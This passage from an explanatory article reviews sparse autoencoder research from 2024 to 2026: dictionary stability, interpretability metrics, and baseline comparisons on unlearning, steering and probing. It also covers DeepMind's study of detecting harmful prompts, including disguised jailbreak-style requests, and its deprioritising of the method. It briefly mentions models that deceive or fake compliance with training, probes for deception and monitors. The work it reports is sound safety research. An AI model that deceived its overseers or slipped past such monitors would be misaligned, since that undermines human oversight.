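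A readable feature with no match in a second dictionary isn't false, because two dictionaries can divide the same activations in different but useful ways. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up a model's activations and should not expect a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. The lack of a complete list is a serious problem for the plan to check every feature for signs of deception, because another seed would give a different list, but it matters less to somebody who just wants a usable direction for the Golden Gate Bridge.

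It is uncertain how far the result applies to the companies' dictionaries. Sparse autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, as Anthropic's were in 2024, agreed more from run to run than those that capped the number of active features, as OpenAI's did. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and both companies' dictionaries were many times larger than any Paulo and Belrose tested. The two researchers also learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope autoencoders had started from the same seed, so finding similar features in several of those dictionaries is weaker evidence than it appears.

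### Counting features or counting activity

Researchers who sample features at random to avoid cherry-picking still have to decide what to sample. Anthropic gave every feature in the dictionary an equal chance of being drawn. In the research notes that accompanied Google DeepMind's change of priorities in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that an average over such a sample can be misleading, because it gives a feature that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires in every sentence.

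Take an invented dictionary of 1,000 features:

| Kind of feature | Number | Each is active on | Interpretability score | Active on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and readable | 950 | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Broad and unreadable | 50 | 1 token in 5 | 0.2 | 10 |

The ordinary average is (950 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.2) / 1,000, or about 0.87, which looks excellent. Somebody who opens features at random will find 19 out of 20 readable. Now weight each feature by how often it is active:

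(0.95 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2) / 10.95 ≈ 0.26

About 11 features are active on an average token, and ten of them are unreadable, so somebody who starts from a sentence and asks what the model is doing with it will mostly see unreadable features. Smith and colleagues described a similar experience with Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Anyone who types in an arbitrary sentence, they wrote, will find that many of the active features don't match a clear explanation.

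Smith and colleagues described an extreme case, a dictionary in which nearly all the features stand for particular pairs of words and the few others reconstruct everything else. It would have a very high average interpretability score, because the ordinary average counts every feature equally. Real dictionaries are not that bad, but when the team compared several types of sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, the features that fired more often had lower interpretability scores at every level of sparsity tried.

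Changing the sparsity penalty suppressed most of the features that fired on more than about a tenth of tokens, but made reconstruction modestly worse. The researchers were unsure whether this was an improvement. The frequent features might represent something real that nobody could yet interpret, or the new penalty might just split each one into several rarer features that were equally uninterpretable. The weighted average showed a clear difference between the types of autoencoder and the ordinary average did not, which is a good reason to report both.

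The claim that most features are interpretable can be true of the whole dictionary but false of the features active at any given moment. Anthropic's random sample in 2024 addressed the claim about the whole dictionary, but a person using the dictionary to monitor a model would care more about the active features.

### The displayed features after these tests

The Golden Gate Bridge feature holds up fairly well against these tests. It responded to photographs and to text in several languages, which a feature tied to a single token, like those found in random networks, would not do. Features for San Francisco also appeared in all three of Anthropic's dictionaries, so at least that subject did not depend on one lucky run. Nobody has published a proper measurement of how often the bridge feature fails to respond to the bridge, but a few failures would hardly matter for a demonstration.

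The evidence is weaker for the safety features, which supported the larger hopes. Many of them have broad labels, such as deception or the pursuit of power, and absorption does the most damage to features for broad concepts with many narrower varieties. They are also probably too rare in ordinary text for Tian and colleagues to have been able to test them. The labels may still be correct, but the sensitivity of these features is largely unknown.

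## Comparisons with simpler methods, 2024 to 2026

A feature that misses part of its concept can still be useful if it does some job better than the alternatives, which are often simple. Someone who wants a language model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to. To change its behaviour permanently, they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on suitable examples. To detect when it is processing a harmful request, they can train a linear probe. Golden Gate Claude showed that a feature can steer a model, but not that a feature does this better than a prompt or fine-tuning. Casper and others therefore asked for baseline comparisons, which researchers began to publish in late 2024.

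### Making a model forget

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Since a model can get a quarter right by guessing, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. Gemma 2B answered 560 questions correctly at first, but only 172 in every ordering.

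One question was about antibiotic resistance in bats, and a feature for natural selection and adaptation was active on the correct answer. When the researchers switched the feature off, Gemma 2B still chose the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. The model changed its answer only when they forced the feature down to about −20, although a feature never goes below zero by itself. It then chose a wrong option with an equally high probability.

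Farrell and colleagues compared steering with sparse autoencoder features to RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, the two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. Steering damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but damaged its predictions of ordinary web text less. One flaw of RMU was that Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62% of the questions after the treatment. Farrell and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders would need a large change, either in training or in how people intervene with them, to succeed at removing knowledge.

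They also checked what the features contributed. Each time a biology feature fired, they pushed the model in the direction of a random feature instead of the biology feature's own. This worked much worse on Gemma 2 2B. It worked about as well on Gemma 2B, so the dictionary for that model was probably just detecting text about biology, which a probe could also have done.

### Steering against a prompt

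In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, a much broader comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer they tested, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope features, so the dictionary had a feature for every concept, at least according to its label. For the methods that learn from examples, a language model wrote 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without it.

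In the steering test, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the three grades went into a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. An answer that is full of the concept and ignores the question therefore earns nothing, so Golden Gate Claude might well have done badly. In the detection test, the score was the AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over both models:

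| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

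Prompting scored more than five times as high at steering as the features did. The linear probe scored even lower than the features, although it was one of the best detectors, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not necessarily good for producing it.

In Anthropic's small 2024 comparison, which used only one or two texts of each kind, features had outperformed a simpler method, the difference between average activations. With 72 texts of each kind, the simpler method outperformed features on about 59% of concepts.

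Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to bad labels, and their detection scores support this. When they ignored the labels and used the 144 texts to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this was no better than counting words, which does not use the model's activations, and steering did not improve.

### Choosing better features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Some features mainly track what a model is reading, others influence what it writes next, and few do both. For example, when they turned up a feature that fired on the word "primary", Gemma 2 repeated "school" over and over, as if finishing the phrase "primary school". Turning up a feature that promoted the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose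 hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues told the two kinds apart by turning up each feature once on a neutral prompt and measuring whether the words it should promote became more likely. They then dropped the features that scored low and ran AxBench again on Gemma 2 9B. The average steering score was 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 at both.

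They described this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right compared with the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But their own features scored 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering, so the filter multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Other differences in the set-up must account for the rest of the improvement. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting include all 500 concepts.

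In 2024 the main evidence for sparse autoencoders was that people could read their features. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable autoencoders are also better at steering models. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and gave each one an automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score. When they compared the autoencoders in pairs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering in about 65% of cases (a rank correlation of 0.298), where chance would give 50%.

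The correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers used only the features that steered best. They selected these features by how much each one changed the model's confidence about the next word. Someone who wants to steer a model therefore can't rely on the interpretability score to choose a dictionary.

The new selection method raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues reported a gain of 52.52% over the method of Arad and colleagues, but they got this figure by subtracting that method's percentage gain over unselected features from their own. The new scores were 13% to 41% higher than the earlier method's when compared directly. Wang and colleagues' main comparison covered ways of choosing features and did not include prompting.

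Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came closer to the baselines in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange sites, where users tag their own questions. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on posts tagged "baseball" and inactive on others. With the best matches, steering came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several sites. When they sampled 100 features at random and used the public labels, they got roughly the same poor result as Wu and colleagues. This is good evidence that bad labels caused much of the failure in AxBench.

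The full title of their paper claims that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but they acknowledged that prompting still did better. They described steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product. They also chose the features with the clearest labels in the dictionary, rather than starting from a behaviour that somebody needed to change. The method needs labelled posts, so it loses one of the attractions of sparse autoencoders.

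*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is still not the best way to steer a model. A concept can be split across several similar features, and the paper reports that including them may help.

### An early success in probing

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels began comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with probes as a two-week project under Neel Nanda. They published the first results in a post originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

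Researchers had a sensible reason to expect probes built on sparse autoencoder features to do well. An ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B weighs about 3,500 numbers, and with only a few labelled examples it can easily fit a chance pattern in the data. A probe that chooses among 100 features should be less prone to this if the autoencoder has already separated the activations into meaningful concepts. Across more than 60 datasets, the feature-based probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. They beat the baselines more than 60% of the time when a large share of the training labels were wrong.

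In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, reported much worse results from a larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the model's activations, picked the one that did best on data set aside for validation, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with the feature probes added to the candidates. The difference in test scores shows how much a sparse autoencoder would help somebody who has the other methods and cannot see the test answers. It can be negative, because a feature probe may do best on the validation data by luck and then do worse than the ordinary classifier on the test data.

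With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tried four conditions in which they expected features to help more:

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using features |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
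| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Out-of-distribution data | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than the baseline |

For the last two, they compared a feature probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe, because the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data.

One of the altered datasets, which tested recognition of the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong. A single feature recognised the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's bridge feature had been active in several languages, but evidently not every feature with a clear label is.

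### The stronger baseline

In October 2024, Bricken and other Anthropic researchers had also reported that classifiers for detecting misuse of biology did slightly better when they used features than when they used activations. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that this result came from a single dataset, and that Anthropic had used every token in a text while their own probes had used only the last one.

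The Anthropic researchers combined the tokens by taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. For the baseline, they did the same with each number in the activations. Using the same method for both puts the baseline at a disadvantage, as the invented two-neuron model from earlier shows. Suppose a text has one token about bridges, with activations (3, 4), and one about contracts, with activations (3, −4). Taking the highest value of each neuron gives (3, 4), the same result as for a text only about bridges. Taking the highest value of each feature gives 5 for bridges and 5 for contracts, which preserves both topics.

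Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a probe that learns which tokens to look at:

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + aₙ(xₙ·v)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, and v is the direction the probe detects. The weights a sum to 1, and each is proportional to exp(xₜ·q), where q is a second learned direction that sets how much each token counts. In the invented example, setting both v and q to the contract direction gives a score of about 4.99, so this probe would detect the contract too.

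Feature probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's highest value across the text raised this to 19.6%, which could have been published as a success on its own. Adding the new probe to the baselines lowered the share to 8.7%.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression could also reveal the two dataset problems whose discovery had excited the researchers most. One sparse autoencoder feature had seemed to find mistakes in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It fired on "Our love their", for instance, which CoLA lists as grammatical. Three language models, deciding by majority, judged a quarter of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing largely because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset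 more often ended with a full stop.

The researchers already knew which problems to look for when the simpler method found them, so this is weaker evidence than if that method had found them first. They also noted that public websites already offer labels for features, which makes the search easier in practice, and that a dictionary can show several separate influences on a classifier, while a probe gives only one direction.

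Kantamneni and Engels said they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, and were discouraged when promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good baseline. This makes their negative result more credible, since any bias would probably have favoured the features. The test was slightly uneven because they tried five kinds of classifier on the activations and only one on the features, but logistic regression was usually the best of the five. Nearly all of the test used a single layer of the model.

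Kantamneni and colleagues did not regard the study as a verdict on the whole approach, because they thought it possible that even a dictionary of a model's true features would give a probe only a mild advantage. The interpretability company Goodfire has argued that such evaluations may underestimate sparse autoencoders because they mostly use good labels and test data similar to the training data. This describes the 113 datasets fairly well, but Kantamneni and colleagues also corrupted the labels and altered the test data, and neither change gave the features an advantage. Google DeepMind's probing experiment, published the following month, used a different task.

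*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features can outperform fine-tuned models at finding vulnerabilities in Java code. The result is useful for choosing between those two methods, but a baseline using a linear probe on the same activations would test more directly what the autoencoder adds.

### Tasks without good labels

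Features should compare best with simpler methods where labelled examples are hard to get, as in the 2024 study of gender bias by Marks and colleagues that had impressed Casper. If gender and the intended property always go together in the examples, retraining on them cannot teach a classifier which of the two to use, but a person can read the features and remove those about gender. Kantamneni and colleagues counted the study among the promising results for sparse autoencoders, though they noted that each such study examined a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour.

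In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a problem a company already had. Benchify used a language model to write software tests, and the model kept including regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text, when the company did not want them. Benchify had tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers, but had given up on both. Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B on Python code, which took only about nine hours of computing on A100 chips. They used features to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. The features worked better than the baseline, which used directions from probes trained on examples they had collected.

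Samuel Marks, who had led the gender-bias study, wrote that if the result was true, it was the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem "found-in-the-wild". He was most surprised that the features had fewer side effects than prompting. The instructions were so long that when someone reworded them to stop the model from using regular expressions, it began to break other rules. He guessed that larger models would follow such instructions without help.

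He also put the chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe's training data at about 30%, since collecting good examples of regular expressions seemed to him more annoying than difficult. In the same discussion, another commenter asked why nobody simply checked the model's output for regular expressions and had it try again. Marks thought the researchers should test this. A program can find regular expressions in the finished code without looking inside the model. Benchify had not put the feature-based method into production because it was prioritizing other parts of its product.

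## Google DeepMind's negative results and change of priorities, March 2025

Several of the comparisons with simpler methods used dictionaries from Google DeepMind, and on 26 March 2025 the company's interpretability team published its own comparison, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and announced that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders. Lewis Smith and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who contributed equally, wrote the post with Arthur Conmy, Callum McDougall, János Kramár, Tom Lieberum, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. They presented it as informal notes that had not seemed a good fit for a paper.

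These researchers knew how to train sparse autoencoders and had good reason to hope for a better result. All of them except McDougall had also written the 2024 paper on Gemma Scope, the team's large public release of dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gemma Scope* that the release used over 20% of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which Google DeepMind compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. In a progress update earlier in 2024, the team had said its two main goals were to get sparse autoencoders to work on larger models and to study their basic science.

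They had not oversold the method to other researchers, though. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues called sparse autoencoders "an immature technique" and ended their paper with a list of open problems, which Nanda wrote. One group was about improving performance on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines", and its first problem was detecting or fixing jailbreaks. Within eight months the team had tried a version of that problem.

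### Why the team wanted a practical test

One hope for sparse autoencoders was that a model contains a definite set of concepts and that a dictionary could recover them. Smith and colleagues thought current dictionaries were clearly far from doing this, and they were unsure whether such a set exists. But even a rough account of what a model is doing could be enough to debug a strange failure, or to notice that the model is only pretending to go along with its training.

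It is hard to tell whether work toward a rough account is making progress. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders are going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should already make something possible that is otherwise difficult. Even coming close to a good baseline would have been encouraging if they worked in a noticeably different way. A failure would at least provide a test for future versions, as happened with the experiment by Farrell and colleagues on making models forget, which became part of SAEBench.

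I don't think this argument is conclusive, since a new method can perform worse than the old one for years before overtaking it. But the team had to decide what to work on next, so it was reasonable to ask what the method could do at the time.

Smith and colleagues wanted a task with a measurable result that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which sparse autoencoders might do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested the detectors on prompts of a different kind from the training data, where they hoped sparse autoencoder features would help. The task favoured linear probes in one respect, because the researchers knew in advance which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) later pointed out in *Position* that the negative results for sparse autoencoders came from tasks where the concept was already known.

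An invented example shows why the team expected features to do well there. Suppose that two numbers matter. One is 1 when a prompt is about something dangerous and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 when the prompt is a question and 0 otherwise. In the training data, every harmful prompt happens to be a command about something dangerous, and every harmless prompt is a question about something safe. Both numbers separate the two groups perfectly, so an ordinary probe will probably give them equal weight:

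score = danger − question

The probe scores harmful training prompts 1 and harmless ones −1. In testing, it scores both dangerous questions and safe commands 0, so it does no better than guessing. A probe limited to one feature would make no mistakes if it picked danger, because it would score the dangerous questions 1 and the safe commands 0.

Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few clean features to avoid accidental patterns in the same way.

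### How the experiment worked

The team recorded activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probing worked most reliably. Each probe classified whether the user was asking for something harmful. The label depended only on the request, regardless of whether the model complied.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The out-of-distribution set combined harmful requests from AdvBench, internal chat data, and prompts that seem toxic and that models often refuse by mistake.

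The researchers made the task harder by disguising some of the harmful requests with wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also turned harmful-looking texts into innocent requests, for example by asking how many words the text contained. They used some of the disguises and innocent rewordings only in the out-of-distribution set. When they could choose between disguises of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones. The final dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

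Each token in a prompt has its own activations, so the team also had to choose which tokens the probe would use. Taking the highest value across the whole prompt was generally best, but using only the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues guessed that the model naturally gathers information about harm at that point. This could explain why using the whole prompt helped them only slightly, while Anthropic's researchers had found that it significantly improved results with features on a task about misuse of biology.

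After disappointing early results, the team worried that their dictionaries were the cause. Some of the dictionaries in the Gemma Scope release were for the chat model, but the team had trained them on ordinary documents formatted as user messages, without any model-written replies. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues had found that replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions from dictionaries trained on the base model, the version before chat training, did little damage to its predictions, although the reconstructions looked less accurate. They speculated that chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next word. Harmful intent could easily depend on such features, and a dictionary trained without real conversations might miss them.

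So the team trained dictionaries on conversations, both from scratch and by further training the existing ones. Both approaches helped by similar amounts. The team also tried different starting points, reset some features to let them learn something new, and added the probe's own training prompts to the dictionaries' training data. None of these changes made a clear difference to the probes. For the main comparison, the team used the dictionaries with further training because they were the quickest to experiment with.

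When the team reset features before the further training, the new dictionaries could score lower on automated interpretability than the original chat dictionaries but still gave better probes. This fits the weak link that Wang and colleagues later found between how readable features are and how useful they are for steering. Smith and colleagues thought the new features might have had too little training to become readable.

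### What the probes scored

The team measured performance by AUROC, which AxBench calls AUC. Here it is the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

| Probe | Prompts like the training data | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | Just over 0.999 |
| One feature | Much worse, could not fit the training data | Below the linear probe, but close in some cases after chat training |
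| Several features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | Less than 0.003 below the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the linear probe |

Smith and colleagues tried probes that used between 2 and 50 features. They wrote in their summary that about 20 features were needed to fit the training data, but in the detailed results they wrote that five or more largely closed the gap with the linear probe. Two ways of choosing the features gave similar results. Training on chat data closed about half the gap overall.

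Sparse autoencoder features did almost as well as the linear probe on data similar to the training data, but fell further behind on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the features to beat the probe only on unfamiliar prompts.

The last row of the table helps to locate the problem. Here the researchers ran an ordinary linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. They did not intend this as a practical method, but as a way to see what the dictionary had lost. If v is the direction the probe looks for and d₁, d₂, … dₙ are the feature directions, then the probe computes

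v·x̂ = f₁(v·d₁) + f₂(v·d₂) + … + fₙ(v·dₙ) + a constant

A probe on the reconstruction can use every active feature at once and loses only the information that the dictionary failed to rebuild. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, this loss lowered the score by 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kind and by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution prompts. If these are differences in AUROC, like the team's main scores, the share of out-of-distribution pairs put in the wrong order rose from fewer than one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The limit on the number of features therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the reconstruction was missing some of the information that the linear probe relied on.

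With a dictionary that had received chat training, the out-of-distribution loss was 0.039, so the extra training recovered only about a fifth of what was missing. It helped single-feature probes considerably more. I suspect chat training mostly gathered the concept into fewer features and did less to preserve information the dictionary had been discarding, but I am basing this on only two numbers.

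Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probes did in their own right. They expected that people could already use such probes in many ways to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. A linear probe on this model's activations contains about 3,500 learned numbers, compared with roughly 900 million in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,000 features for the same activations. However, each task needs its own probe, while one dictionary can serve many tasks.

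Later work supports the basic finding about probes. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that linear probes detected harmful intent with an AUROC above 0.9, including on held-out data, before the model began to answer. Smith and colleagues also cited work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed sparse autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

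However, an AUROC near 1 does not make a probe ready to use as an alarm. Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.9995 can mean. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 prompts will set off 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Somebody would need a second, more resource-intensive check to sort them.

The probes might also do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes artificial cases in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In these cases, a linear probe could fit the training data well but fail badly on new combinations of the same concepts. Smith and colleagues had already written that they couldn't extrapolate confidently to every out-of-distribution setting.

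### The question-mark feature

The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting questions rather than harm.

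The formatting contained other giveaways, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team made it consistent across the two datasets and ran the comparison on the cleaned data.

This complicates the main result, because using a sparse autoencoder to clean the data helped the linear probes too. Without the cleaning, the probes would presumably have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues admitted that this slightly biased the comparison against sparse autoencoders. They did not report a test of linear probes on the uncleaned data, which would help show whether it is useful to have a sparse autoencoder available.

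It is less clear how much credit the dictionary deserves. In one part of the post, the researchers wrote that, unless they had read through the data by hand, it was not clear they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. Elsewhere they thought they could plausibly have found it without sparse autoencoders, given more time. They pointed out that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws more simply, by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scored highest. For this flaw, I find the view that gives the dictionary more credit fairly convincing. Reading a few dozen prompts would probably have revealed the flaw, but the researchers hadn't noticed it until a feature led them to it.

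Because the flaw is in the data and not in the model, people can look for it with one model's dictionary before using the data to train something on another model. A company could use the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 to inspect the training data for a much larger model that has no dictionary. This is a more modest use than explaining how a model works internally, and Smith and colleagues noted that sparse autoencoders had seemed useful here for investigating datasets as much as models.

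### Why the features may have failed

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: noise, which is specific to the training examples; accidental patterns, like the question marks, which hold across the whole dataset but not beyond it; and patterns that belong to the concept itself. Both kinds of probe did nearly perfectly on new prompts from the datasets used in training, so noise was not the problem. The probes trained on features must have relied more on accidental patterns than the linear probe did, and the team offered four possible reasons.

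Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence. If so, a probe with a few features would fail even with a perfect dictionary. Smith and colleagues considered this the most worrying possibility for the method, because people want to detect things like harmful intent whether or not the concept is simple. The lack of a simple combination could also mean only that the concept is vague and depends on the values of whoever labelled the prompts, but then it is surprising that a linear probe found a direction that worked so well on other people's datasets.

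Alternatively, the basic concepts might be there but the dictionary might have learned them badly. Feature absorption is one way this could happen.

A third possibility is that the dictionary lacked some of the necessary directions, so the probe had to approximate them with other features. The loss in the reconstruction is direct evidence that something relevant was missing, but it can't show whether this caused most of the failure.

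Finally, restricting a probe to a few readable features only helps if they are the right ones, and the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real concept. In the invented example, the question feature fits the training data as well as the danger feature does. If a one-feature probe picks the question feature, it will score every safe command higher than every dangerous question. Its AUROC will be 0, worse than the 0.5 of the ordinary probe that used both features.

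The team guessed that several of these were happening together. Badly learned or missing concepts would be a reason to train better dictionaries. If the problem was accidental features, a person could instead read the features and remove the irrelevant ones before training the probe. Smith and colleagues thought they had in effect already done this when they cleaned the data, which helped both methods.

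The DeepMind researchers also became less sure of their initial prediction, writing that in hindsight they were a lot more confused about whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. This uncertainty weakens the experiment as a test of whether sparse autoencoders find a model's real concepts, but it does not make their features any more useful for detecting harmful requests.

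### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but said they would not have changed direction because of them alone. Nanda made the same point in an exchange on X, which Marks later copied into the comments. The team also gave weight to the negative results on unlearning, steering and probing by Farrell, Wu, Kantamneni and their colleagues, and to known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity. They thought the few successes against clear baselines came mostly from niche or contrived settings, such as keeping regular expressions out of code, where the concept is simple and a dictionary probably captures it easily. But they saw some "signs of life" in unlearning for image generators, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about collections of text.

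The Google DeepMind team drew its conclusion from the overall pattern of results, since one failure was weak evidence when nobody knew which tasks suited sparse autoencoders best. The team argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing tasks on which it outperformed other methods.

To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that a valuable method would beat the baseline on half of all sensible tasks and a mediocre one on a tenth of them, and that a researcher initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. One failure lowers the probability that the method is valuable from 50% to 36%, and four independent failures lower it to 9%.

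The four main failures were not really independent, though. Google DeepMind's team wrote one of the studies, and its members co-wrote two others, Conmy with Farrell, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda with Kantamneni. All four studies also relied mainly on Gemma models, so a weakness particular to the dictionaries for those models could have affected several of the results at once. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the number of papers suggests. But the people who had built Gemma Scope were among those most likely to notice if the dictionaries were unusually poor.

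The decision was narrower than the post's title suggested. The team wrote that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research aimed at understanding and improving sparse autoencoders, and that sparse autoencoders "will remain a tool in our toolkit". It also said that it was not committing to giving up on them, and that it did not think they were useless or that nobody should work on them. Google DeepMind returned to them in December 2025, when it released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), again includes sparse autoencoders.

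Smith and colleagues no longer expected that a little extra work on sparse autoencoders would make models easy to understand. They thought that sparse autoencoders and related techniques were unlikely to be a "gamechanger" any time soon, and wrote that such techniques "plausibly never will be". In their view, the field's large investment had made most sense when it seemed that the method might transform everything else in interpretability. Since this now looked less likely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". The summary at the top of the post, probably the part that most people read, omits the word "somewhat".

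The team named three subjects it would explore instead. One was model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed. Another was "model organisms" of deception, which are models that researchers train to deceive in order to have known cases to study. The team also wanted to interpret thinking models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. None of these rules out using sparse autoencoders, and the researchers were still particularly excited about using them to explore mysterious failures in models.

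The DeepMind team recommended that people still working on sparse autoencoders spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which earlier researchers had worked hard to improve. They thought it would be more valuable to take a known fault, work out why it happens and check whether a change fixes it. As an example of recent progress, they cited the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, a fairly small change to the training loss that had substantially reduced absorption. They also suggested looking for ways to train dictionaries with much less compute, or for other methods of grouping activations that give similar results. If nobody expects a dictionary to contain a model's true concepts, it may be sensible to accept a somewhat worse one that takes far less compute to train.

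Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to this research if they found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the method's core problems, though they did not say how much progress would be enough. They had found it extremely hard to tell which of those problems were fundamental and which might still be fixed.

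## How researchers and the press responded in spring 2025

On 27 March 2025, the day after Google DeepMind's post, Anthropic published two papers on a method closely related to sparse autoencoders. Researchers argued about DeepMind's post in its comments and on X, while journalists wrote about Anthropic's papers.

### The exchange on X

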